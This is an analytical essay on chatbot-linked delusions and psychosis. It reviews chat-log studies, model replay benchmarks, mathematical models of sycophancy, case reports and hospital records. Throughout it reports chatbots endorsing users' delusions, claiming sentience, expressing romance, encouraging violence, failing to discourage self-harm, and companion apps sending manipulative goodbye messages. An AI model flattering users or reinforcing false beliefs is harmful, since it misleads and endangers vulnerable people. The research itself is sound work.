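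Two researchers read all of these user messages, but the language model classified the chatbots' replies. The percentages also depend heavily on a few people, since only three users wrote five or more of the suicidal messages and only two wrote five or more of the violent ones. The percentages are good evidence that chatbots sometimes encouraged violence, but a poor guide to how often they would do so with other users.

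### Who influenced whom

Because logs preserve the order of messages, they contain some information about which side was influencing the other. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 users' logs to compare two accounts. On one, users drive the delusion and the chatbot only echoes them. On the other, the chatbot influences the user as well. Their model for the second account predicts the log-odds that a user's next message will endorse a delusion as

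α + β_C × z_C + β_U × z_U

where C stands for the chatbot and U for the user. Each z goes up when that side sends a delusional message and then decays exponentially with each turn, and each β sets how strongly it counts. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the statistical model fit the data far worse. The test statistic was 2,988, and about 8 would have been significant at the 5% level. A user's delusional message had a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot (5.68) than the chatbot's had on the user (1.25). But the user's effect halved in 0.46 turns and the chatbot's in 0.81, so the chatbot's influence was larger after about two turns.

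The strongest influence, on average, was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Its earlier messages nearly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion, and raised the odds that the user would by about half. This makes sense because a language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, so a conversation full of secret missions is likely to produce more of them. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

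This evidence shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones, even after accounting for what the user wrote before. Economists call this Granger causality. It does not establish that chatbots changed what users believed, because something outside the chat, such as a developing manic episode, could influence both the chatbot's messages and the user's later ones.

Errors in the labels add to the problem. Most human raters agreed with only 67% of the software's "delusional" labels on user messages, and the software missed a fifth of the user messages that most raters judged delusional. Suppose a user who already holds a delusion writes something ambiguous, and the software misses it. The chatbot then echoes the user in plainly delusional terms, and the software labels that reply delusional. The reply will help to predict the user's next message even if it changed nothing,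 because it reflects what the user already believed. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as error-free. I consider their result real but modest evidence that users and chatbots influenced each other.

### What users and their relatives report

Chat logs leave out most of what happened away from the screen. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people submitted through a form on the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. About two-thirds of the accounts involved ChatGPT. Two raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third settled disagreements.

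The raters found delusions in 102 accounts, or 55.1%. Of these, 56.9% included grandiose beliefs and 34.3% included persecutory ones. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (46.1%), followed by religion (17.6%), mystical ideas about technology (16.7%) and scientific or pseudoscientific discoveries (15.7%). Unrelated users often arrived at similar ideas, which may help explain where the ideas came from.

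In 50 of the 102 accounts (49.0%), the chatbot had validated the belief. It may have done so in others too, because the form for relatives had no question about whether the chatbot had agreed, and validation was counted only if relatives mentioned it. The form did include a question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person, which probably helped make that theme the most common.

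Accounts from relatives and friends reported social isolation more often than users' own accounts did, by 54 percentage points. A user who has spent three weeks talking to a chatbot may not feel isolated, or people who write in about somebody else may be describing worse cases. Even clinicians found the short accounts hard to judge. Before a third rater stepped in, the first two had agreed on only 70.8% of the accounts about whether delusions were present (a kappa of 0.52).

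The survey can't independently confirm the chat-log findings. Many of the 19 users in the chat-log study came from the same support group as the survey respondents, so some people may be in both samples. Everyone who filled in the survey also already believed that a chatbot had done harm. Someone who dropped a wild theory after a chatbot said it was wrong would have had no reason to respond.

Interviews better show how people went from ordinary use to a delusional spiral. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through one. They had often started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense work with the chatbot on a large theory. Some came to treat the chatbot as an "intellectual authority", and some contacted outsiders or pursued patents because of what it told them. If they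 remember correctly, they took the chatbot's praise seriously partly because it had already been useful for other things.

### Whether other chatbots would have replied the same way

GPT-4o produced about 81% of the messages in the logs for which the researchers could identify the model, so the findings might describe one unusually flattering product. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DelusionEval* by replaying parts of the real conversations to other models. They chose 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users' logs. At each user message, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point, had it write the next reply, and used another model to score the reply on 16 of the original codes. They returned to the original transcript for the next user message, so the conversation never included the tested model's own earlier replies.

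The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, in stretches of conversation chosen because the original chatbot had often shown that behaviour. A higher figure is better only in the last column.

| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
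| GPT-4o, replayed | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

Replayed GPT-4o is a fairer baseline for measuring progress than the top row. The researchers picked the worst stretches they could find, so almost any fresh set of replies would look better, including GPT-4o's own. Compared with replayed GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 did far better, Gemini 3.1 Pro did only a little better on delusions, and Grok 4.20 did considerably worse. These models were current in the spring of 2026. Newer and larger models did not reliably do better, and more reasoning before the reply made little difference. The behaviour is therefore not unique to GPT-4o, but its degree varies between chatbots.

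The replay may also understate the problem. It left out ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and any hidden instructions from OpenAI, either of which might help explain why the original replies were so much worse than GPT-4o's replayed ones. On the other hand, a model that had been in the conversation from the start might have kept it from reaching that point.

Moore and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with longer conversation histories. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of cases in which it failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment by about 6, even after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Because the researchers controlled how much history the model received, the experiment provides evidence that the original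 logs can't, that long conversations made the chatbot itself less safe. But no user read the new replies, so the experiment can't show whether a safer answer would have changed anybody's mind.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an analysis of 35,390 excerpts that users of the companion app Replika had chosen to share. The chatbot began some of the harmful exchanges and went along with others that the user had started. The review also covers research on companion apps that sent manipulative messages when users said goodbye, to keep them from leaving. This technique is not among the 28 codes. It has a clearer commercial purpose than flattery, and one companion app, Flourish, did not use it.

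## Telling a strengthened belief from a new one

In the chat logs, the user usually supplied the delusion and the chatbot went along with it. Going along takes very little persuasive power. Convincing people of something they had no inclination to believe is much harder, so what the crisis cases show about persuasion depends heavily on how often the chatbot created a belief and how often it only strengthened one. Google DeepMind's researchers made a similar distinction when they counted "strengthened" and "flipped" beliefs separately in their experiments.

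Strengthening can still ruin a life, because people act on certainties in ways they would not act on suspicions.

### How agreement can make a reasonable person certain

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user talking to a flattering bot. The user is an ideal Bayesian, which means she changes her confidence by exactly the right amount for each piece of evidence, given what she assumes about its source. She is unsure about one question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model, they are. Each round of conversation has four steps.

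1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 30% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view in 30% of rounds.
2. The bot looks up two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks at random. A sycophantic bot picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and may make it up.
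4. The user updates her confidence as if the bot were impartial, and the next round begins.

A report that favours "dangerous" is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (0.6 against 0.4), so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, one such report takes her to only 60%. But 12 more confirmations than contradictions take her to odds of about 130 to 1 (1.5 multiplied by itself 12 times), which is over 99%. The bot has no position on vaccines and backs whichever opinion she voiced last.

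Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became 99% confident of the false view. With an impartial bot, this almost never happened. With a bot that invented facts, it happened more often the more the bot flattered, reaching half of all conversations when the bot always flattered. A bot that always flatters gives the user no information about vaccines, so a user who starts at 50% is equally likely to end up certain of either answer. A bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often.

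Limiting the bot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't end it. When the bot has two true facts to choose from, at least one supports the false view in 64% of rounds, whereas an impartial bot would report such a fact in 40%. Even a bot that flattered in only a tenth of rounds caused more spirals than an impartial one.

Chandra and colleagues also made the simulated user suspect that the bot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how often from its replies. She spiralled much less. A bot that invented facts still misled her more than an impartial one did when it flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds, but when it flattered her more often, she tended to notice and stop trusting it. She had more trouble with a bot that flattered her using only true facts, probably because selected facts look more like honest reporting than invented ones do. Real people may do worse. Allan Brooks and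 Eugene Torres both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but carried on.

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in their model are arbitrary, so we can't use them to estimate how many real users will spiral. But the model does show that a person can become certain of something false without being stupid or ill, even if the chatbot has no skill at argument.

### Why agreement rarely starts a spiral

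The results of these simulations depend heavily on the user starting at 50% confidence in the false view. If she instead gave it a chance of 1 in 1,000, she would need about 29 net confirmations to reach 99%, and the first 17 would only get her to even odds.

She is also unlikely to get those confirmations, because the bot confirms only what she says. In the first round, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of voicing the false view. Otherwise she calls vaccines safe, the sycophantic bot agrees, and she doubts the false view even more. If the bot always flatters, the chance that she ever voices the false view is about 0.3%. If she does, a single confirmation raises her belief in it from 0.1% to 0.15%.

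Under the same rules, with a bot that always flatters and can invent facts, a user who starts out 40% confident in the false view has about a 26% chance of spiraling into certainty. The chance falls to about 10% for a user who starts at 31%, about 3% at 23%, and roughly 1 in 4,400 at 10%. Agreement is therefore far more likely to convince a person who is wavering than one who thinks the idea is silly.

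Real conversations leave more room for new beliefs than the model does, because people type things they don't believe, out of curiosity or for a story. A sceptic who plays along can prompt the chatbot to agree, which a sceptic in the model could hardly ever do. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, one user who was writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it after it wrote love letters.

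The model also includes only one question, and the user always speaks first. A real chatbot can reply with a grander version of what she said, or bring up something else entirely. The model can't be used to estimate how persuasive either would be.

### An experiment on finding a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, put a related account to the test with real people. In their mathematics, the chatbot draws its examples from the user's own guess instead of from the world. Write d₀ for what users had seen before the chat, d₁ for the chatbot's first example and h for any hypothesis. Then, averaged over many users,

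average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

When a sycophantic chatbot keeps giving each user examples of her own guess, she grows more certain of it, but the average belief across users stays the same. If users on average gave an idea a 30% chance before the chat, they still do afterwards.

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and asked them to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but 2-4-6 can easily suggest a narrower rule, such as "numbers that increase by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then saw another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. If a participant had guessed "increases by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, while a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the true rule, so the confirming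 chatbot misled people with true examples, much as the truthful flatterer does in the Chandra model.

| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

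In a fifth group the chatbot praised participants' thinking, with no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule.

The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming feedback could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). The difference between random sequences and the default chatbot is unlikely to be due to chance, and the differences in confidence are also clear. The default chatbot's result is the most worrying because it did no better than the chatbot instructed to confirm, even though nobody had told it to flatter anyone.

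Most of the gap in confidence, though, comes from people who lost confidence in their guesses after seeing sequences that didn't fit them. People who got confirmation gained less than 10 points. The confirming chatbot mainly kept people from seeing evidence that would have made them doubt their guesses. Because people had made those guesses themselves, the experiment is good evidence, on a small scale, that a chatbot can strengthen a belief, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot can create one.

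The task was also a puzzle with nothing at stake, and it took the typical participant only 5.4 minutes. In the random-sequence group, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group, so the people left in each group may not be quite comparable.

### Whether shared themes point to belief creation

The main argument that chatbots create beliefs is that different users end up with similar ones. People who have never met report that their chatbot has woken up, that they have a special bond with it and that it has revealed something of cosmic importance. By this reasoning, if chatbots only amplified what users brought, the delusions should be as varied as the users, so their similarity suggests that the models supply the content.

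*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an online essay from September 2025, is the fullest statement of this view. Its author looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners posted on behalf of AI "personas" they said they had awakened. The same subjects recurred in these posts, especially spirals, recursion and the personas' own consciousness. The author found almost nothing like this before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, and traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o. The timing is evidence that the product was a cause, since human nature did not change that spring.

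Experiments without a human user offer better evidence because no user could have supplied the theme. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on conversations between two copies of its model Claude Opus 4, which it had given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, and some to strings of spiral symbols. Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. Anthropic also saw the same drift within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a task or a role to play.

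Some models from other companies do this too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models hold 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. Four of the models, from four companies, reached the spiritual stage in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. The study did not include GPT-4o, the model that matters most for the crisis cases.

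One possible explanation is that small tendencies compound. If each copy of a model returns a slightly stronger version of what it received, a slight tendency toward mystical language could come to dominate a long conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026) discuss this idea in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* and report a result consistent with it. When copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics, each model had settled into its own characteristic way of talking by the end, whatever the topic. A user who responds warmly to a chatbot's mystical remarks and repeats them may reinforce the tendency as a second copy would. But when they paired different models, the partners influenced each other, some much more strongly than others, so the drift depends on the conversation partner.

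The choice of model also matters when users are in the conversation. Reviewers of the test conversations in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-4o at one point claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me", while GPT-5 avoided such claims.

There are good replies to the argument from shared themes. Novels and films about machines becoming conscious are much older than chatbots, and both models and users have learned from them. Someone who spends weeks talking to software that calls itself "I" needs little prompting to wonder whether it is conscious. Users in the chat-log study often raised the idea first. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. One user gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness.

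The users also had more in common than it seems. In the few transcripts found for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the user had often begun by pasting in a "seed" prompt from the internet, written to bring out an awakened persona. The essay lists an interest in mysticism and heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis among the strongest predictors of who was affected. It also treats certain alchemical symbols as a good sign that an account fits the pattern, and accounts selected that way are bound to look alike. Recruitment through the Human Line Project may also have made the chat logs more alike. Someone who believes his chatbot has awakened will recognise himself in reports of similar cases and get in touch, but someone whose chatbot persuaded him to distrust his dentist perhaps won't.

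People have long built delusions out of the technology around them. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one version through invisible wires connected to the bed. Mehta and colleagues point out that radio and television later shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. If a patient thinks a newsreader is sending him messages, the newsreader came from television, but we wouldn't say that television persuaded him.

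These replies account for much of the similarity between cases. They don't explain why two copies of Claude, talking with no user present, reliably end up discussing consciousness and cosmic unity, so some models very likely supply some of the themes. But supplying a theme is only part of creating a belief, since millions of people must have read a mystical paragraph from a chatbot and thought no more about it. A list of common themes can't show whether users already leaned towards an idea or came to believe it because of what the chatbot wrote.

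### Placing a case between the two poles

That takes the record of an individual case, and the following steps are a reasonable way to go through one.

1. Split the delusion into separate claims. Brooks's belief that numbers can change over time and his belief that he had broken the banks' encryption have different histories.
2. Find who first voiced each claim. Look in earlier conversations too, and count prompts and documents that the user pasted in as the user's words.
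3. Establish how far the user already leaned towards it, from old messages and from people who knew them. If there is no evidence about this, leave the claim unplaced.
4. Check whether the user asked for it. Someone who requests a prophecy or a role-play has invited the chatbot to make things up.
5. See what happened when the user had doubts. A belief that grew on agreement alone needed little persuasion. If the user resisted and the chatbot then argued them round, that is the best sign of persuasive power a log can contain.
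6. If possible, give the same user messages to other models. If only one model comes up with the claim, the user's words alone don't explain it.

The table applies the second, third and fourth steps to some of the cases so far. The last row comes from the chat-log study.

| Claim | Who voiced it first | Earlier leaning | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soelberg's mother had tried to drug him | Soelberg | Unknown | Probably strengthening |
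| Numbers might change over time | Brooks | A passing thought | Strengthening |
| Brooks had broken the banks' encryption | ChatGPT, after he asked about uses for his theory | None in the published chats | Close to creation |
| Torres was one of the "Breakers" | ChatGPT, by his account | Curiosity about simulation theory | In between, on thin evidence |
| "Stillness Wave Theory" is a new physics | The chatbot, after a request for mind-blowing insights | A wish for such ideas | Close to creation, at the user's request |

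Brooks appears near both ends, so a single label for his case would be misleading. On the day he asked about pi, he would probably have laughed at the suggestion that he could break into banks. A few days later, after ChatGPT had praised his theory and given it a name, the same suggestion was a fairly small step from what he already believed. A chatbot that could never talk someone into an outlandish belief all at once may still get them there in steps, if they are already leaning towards each new belief when it comes up. This takes less persuasive power than one would expect from how far apart the first and last beliefs are.

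## Separating the chatbot's effect from the user's vulnerability

People who already lean towards an idea need little persuading, and early psychosis can make people lean towards very strange ideas. So before treating a crisis case as evidence of persuasion, we need some idea of how much the chatbot contributed and how much came from the user's existing state.

### Three ways to link chatbots and psychosis

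López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports three possibilities that Karthik Sarma and his colleagues at UCSF are considering. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of an episode already under way. It may worsen or hasten an illness in someone predisposed to it. Or it may cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it. Sarma told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in a person with no underlying vulnerability, but that nobody knows for sure.

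The three hypotheses lead to different predictions.

| What to look for | Use is a symptom | Use worsens or hastens illness | Use causes illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Early signs, then heavy use | Early signs, heavy use, then a sharp decline | Heavy use by a healthy person, then early signs |
| First episodes in the whole population | No change | A temporary rise, if episodes come sooner | A lasting rise |
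| After the person stops using the chatbot | The illness runs its course | The illness eases or slows | The person may recover without other treatment |
| A switch to a less flattering chatbot | No difference | Milder or later episodes | Fewer episodes |

If chatbots only brought every first episode forward by three months, the first year would contain 15 months' worth of episodes, a rise of 25%, and the rate would then return to normal. A researcher who looked only at that first year could easily conclude that chatbots were causing episodes in people who would otherwise never have had one.

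The line between worsening an illness and causing one is also less clear than the table suggests, because most people who are predisposed to psychosis never develop it. According to the review *Can We Predict Psychosis Outside the Clinical High-Risk State?*, 4.4 in every 1,000 people who showed signs of being at risk of depression developed a psychotic disorder each year. That is many times the rate in the general population, but more than 99% of them did not develop one in any given year. If a chatbot triggered an episode in one of these people, it would have caused an illness that the person, though already vulnerable, might never have developed otherwise.

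### What "no psychiatric history" means

News reports about crisis cases often stress that the person had no psychiatric history. This can mean that they had never been psychotic, that they had never needed psychiatric treatment, or that nothing about them raised their risk. The first is true by definition of anyone having a first psychotic episode, whether or not they used a chatbot.

Reports also leave out relevant details about users. The UCSF case report *You're Not Crazy* lists factors that can go unnoticed unless a doctor takes a careful history, including mild or undiagnosed illness, lost sleep, recent trauma, a family history of psychosis, cannabis, prescribed stimulants and caffeine. In the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 54.7% of users mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis but only 8.9% of relatives and friends did, probably because the relatives' and friends' form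 didn't ask about one.

Lost sleep matters here because so many of the people in these cases were up all night. *ONLY IN DREAMS* (Brás, Costa and colleagues, 2022) notes that sleep deprivation can bring on hallucinations and delusions even in healthy people. *Sleep disruptions and the pathway to psychosis* (Kim, Prasad and colleagues) describes a previously stable patient with no psychiatric history who became acutely psychotic while sleeping badly. If that patient had spent those nights talking to a chatbot, the case would look much like those in the newspapers.

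One published case comes closer to having no obvious explanation. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer who became paranoid and stopped sleeping. She had no psychiatric history, neurological illness or drug problem. But she had been under mounting stress, was somewhat socially anxious and had a mother who had been treated for depression.

If a list of risk factors is long enough, almost everybody has at least one of them. After any episode, a doctor could find poor sleep, a bereavement or too much coffee, so the claim that chatbots harm only vulnerable people would be impossible to refute. To find out which factors matter, researchers would have to count how often they occur among equally heavy chatbot users who stayed well.

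### The woman who looked for her brother

Joseph Pierre and three UCSF colleagues had access to both their patient's medical history and her chat logs when they wrote *You're Not Crazy*. The patient, whom they call Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional with diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic. She had also worked with language models and understood how they operate.

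Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She began using GPT-4o after being on call left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". Some of her questions were mundane, but she also asked whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up a second night with the chatbot, giving it details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also gave her a long list of traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast, believing she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing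 her.

Her doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. The delusions cleared, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She also went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she again came to believe she was in contact with her brother. This time she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

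| Factor | Before the first admission | Before the second |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of sleep | On call, then with the chatbot | During air travel |
| Methylphenidate | Yes | Yes, restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Stopped after discharge |
| Heavy chatbot use | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot encouraged the delusion | Yes | Largely not |

When doctors suspect that a drug causes a symptom, they check whether the symptom goes away when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient resumes it. Ms. A's relapse resembles this test, but we can't use it to determine which factor mattered, because she went back to the stimulant, the sleepless nights and the chatbot at about the same time.

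The only clear difference between the two episodes was that the chatbot encouraged her less in the second, and she became ill again anyway. Pierre and his colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But it is weaker evidence about her first episode, because by the time she relapsed she had already been psychotic once and had a belief about her brother to return to, which the earlier chats had helped to build. Pierre and his colleagues conclude from the logs that ChatGPT played a "facilitating or mediating role" in the first episode, which seems fair.

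The chatbot doesn't account for all of her lost sleep either. She lost the first night to work but spent the second talking to ChatGPT. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that chatbots may disturb sleep because they are always available, and may also draw people away from spending time with others. If so, a researcher who subtracted the effect of poor sleep would also subtract part of the chatbot's effect. But a chatbot can keep someone awake without persuading them of anything, as a video game can, so it could contribute to psychosis without showing much persuasive power.

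Other case reports also involve several possible causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but they attribute the episode itself to a drug. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. When her parents brought her to hospital, she had cold symptoms and a slight fever, and had not slept at all for a week.

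### What hospital records add

Søren Dinesen Østergaard had warned about chatbots and delusions in 2023. He and two colleagues later looked for cases in the records of a whole psychiatric service, which had treated 53,974 patients in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched nearly 11 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

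Two of the researchers read these notes and agreed that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

The 38 patients amount to about 7 in every 10,000, but that is only the rate at which staff recorded such cases, since nobody had told them to ask about chatbots. The researchers say the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. But in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating grandiose delusions and paranoia. He may well be right, but a search of patient notes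 can't show that chatbots have this effect.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes the Vanderbilt search in detail. The search covered notes from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and compared the 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis with two other groups.

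| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis (28) | Neutral chatbot use (17) | Delusions about AI, no recorded use (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 | 3 | 8 |
| Had taken psychiatric medication | 25 | 16 | 24 |
| Had been in a psychiatric hospital | 16 | 14 | 22 |

These figures show that people in a first episode of psychosis may already have a history of psychiatric treatment. Only three of the 28 had never taken psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 people in a first episode had. All of them came from a service for people who needed mental health care, so a high rate of past treatment is unsurprising. But a reporter could truthfully have written that any of the 17 had no history of psychosis.

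Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. They suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible. If people hold their strange beliefs less firmly at that stage, it would fit the idea that agreement most affects someone who is still wavering. A more mundane possible explanation is that doctors and relatives search for a reason when someone first becomes psychotic, so they may ask about chatbots more than they would at a later episode.

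The study also can't test whether chatbots make psychosis worse, because it included patients in the main group only if their notes already indicated that a chatbot had done so. Researchers would need to compare people who became psychotic with similar people who did not, and find out how much each group had used chatbots before the first signs of illness. Little work of this kind exists. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Sarma and his colleagues are inviting UCSF patients to share their chat logs for comparison with their medical records.

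### How many cases coincidence would produce

Some users would become psychotic with or without chatbots, and research gives a narrower estimate of how many than the range NIMH cites. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated that 26.6 in every 100,000 have a first episode each year. With a rounded rate of 25, a billion users would have

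1,000,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 250,000

first episodes a year, or nearly 700 a day.

The rate is a rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 22.0 to 31.7, four-fifths of the studies came from Europe, and the results varied widely by location. The average may also be too low for the heaviest users. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out that psychotic illness tends to emerge at the ages when people use these tools most.

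Not all of these people will talk to a chatbot about their delusions. But people in the early stages of a first episode often type their strange ideas into search engines, and many now use a chatbot instead. If only 1 in 100 of these people discussed their delusions with a chatbot, there would still be 2,500 cases a year in which somebody with no history of psychosis fell ill and left a chat log full of delusions. The Human Line Project received 185 usable accounts through its form in six months, and many of those did not involve delusions. So the number of known cases is not, by itself, evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

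The same arithmetic makes it hard to rule out an effect. If chatbots raised the rate of first episodes by 5%, a billion users would have 12,500 extra episodes a year. Yet in a country with 5 million adult users, the yearly total would rise only from 1,250 to about 1,313. Chance alone can move a total of that size by about 70 in either direction, so the increase could easily be mistaken for normal variation.

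The calculation applies only to illnesses a psychiatrist would diagnose as psychosis. It doesn't cover Adam Raine, who had no delusions, and it may not cover Allan Brooks.

### Evidence that could still show an effect

Timing is useful only if researchers can date the start of the illness as well as the start of the chats. Early symptoms of psychosis can appear long before a breakdown, so heavy chatbot use that begins months before a crisis could itself be a symptom. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* similarly says that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people may all come before a marked decline. The 13-year-old's chat log began three months before she reached hospital, but that doesn't establish that the chats began before her illness.

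Changes to the product offer a better test, because a company usually makes them for reasons unrelated to any one user's mental state. Ms. A, for example, was upgraded to GPT-5 automatically. If flattery matters, episodes among heavy users should become milder or rarer after a switch to a less flattering model, but if heavy use is only a symptom, they should continue as before. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the 86 harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update to GPT-4o was too flattering, and it also let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. The timing is suggestive, but the form opened in August 2025, when newspapers were running many such stories, and people may have been readier to report recent events. Hospitals could provide much stronger evidence by asking every new patient the same questions about chatbots before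 and after each change.

A link between heavier use and greater harm would also help, if researchers could show which came first. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, using a 21-item questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis and the distress these caused. Of the 846 respondents who had used generative AI, 241 scored high enough to count as at elevated risk, although only a clinician could have confirmed that risk.

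| Response | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Usually spent more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| AI had shown them how others try to control their actions | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| AI told them things that only they can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% |

People at elevated risk used chatbots more often than others, but the difference in session length could easily be due to chance. Respondents who had never used AI had about the same average risk score as those who had. This is evidence that merely using a chatbot doesn't affect a typical young adult much, but it isn't evidence against a large effect on a few.

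The striking responses about control and secret messages are partly circular, because someone who gets a high risk score for feeling watched or singled out will tend to feel that way about AI too. Since Buck and Maheux surveyed everyone only once, they also can't tell whether chatbots made people's symptoms worse, whether people with symptoms sought out chatbots, or whether something else, such as loneliness, led to both the symptoms and the chatbot use.

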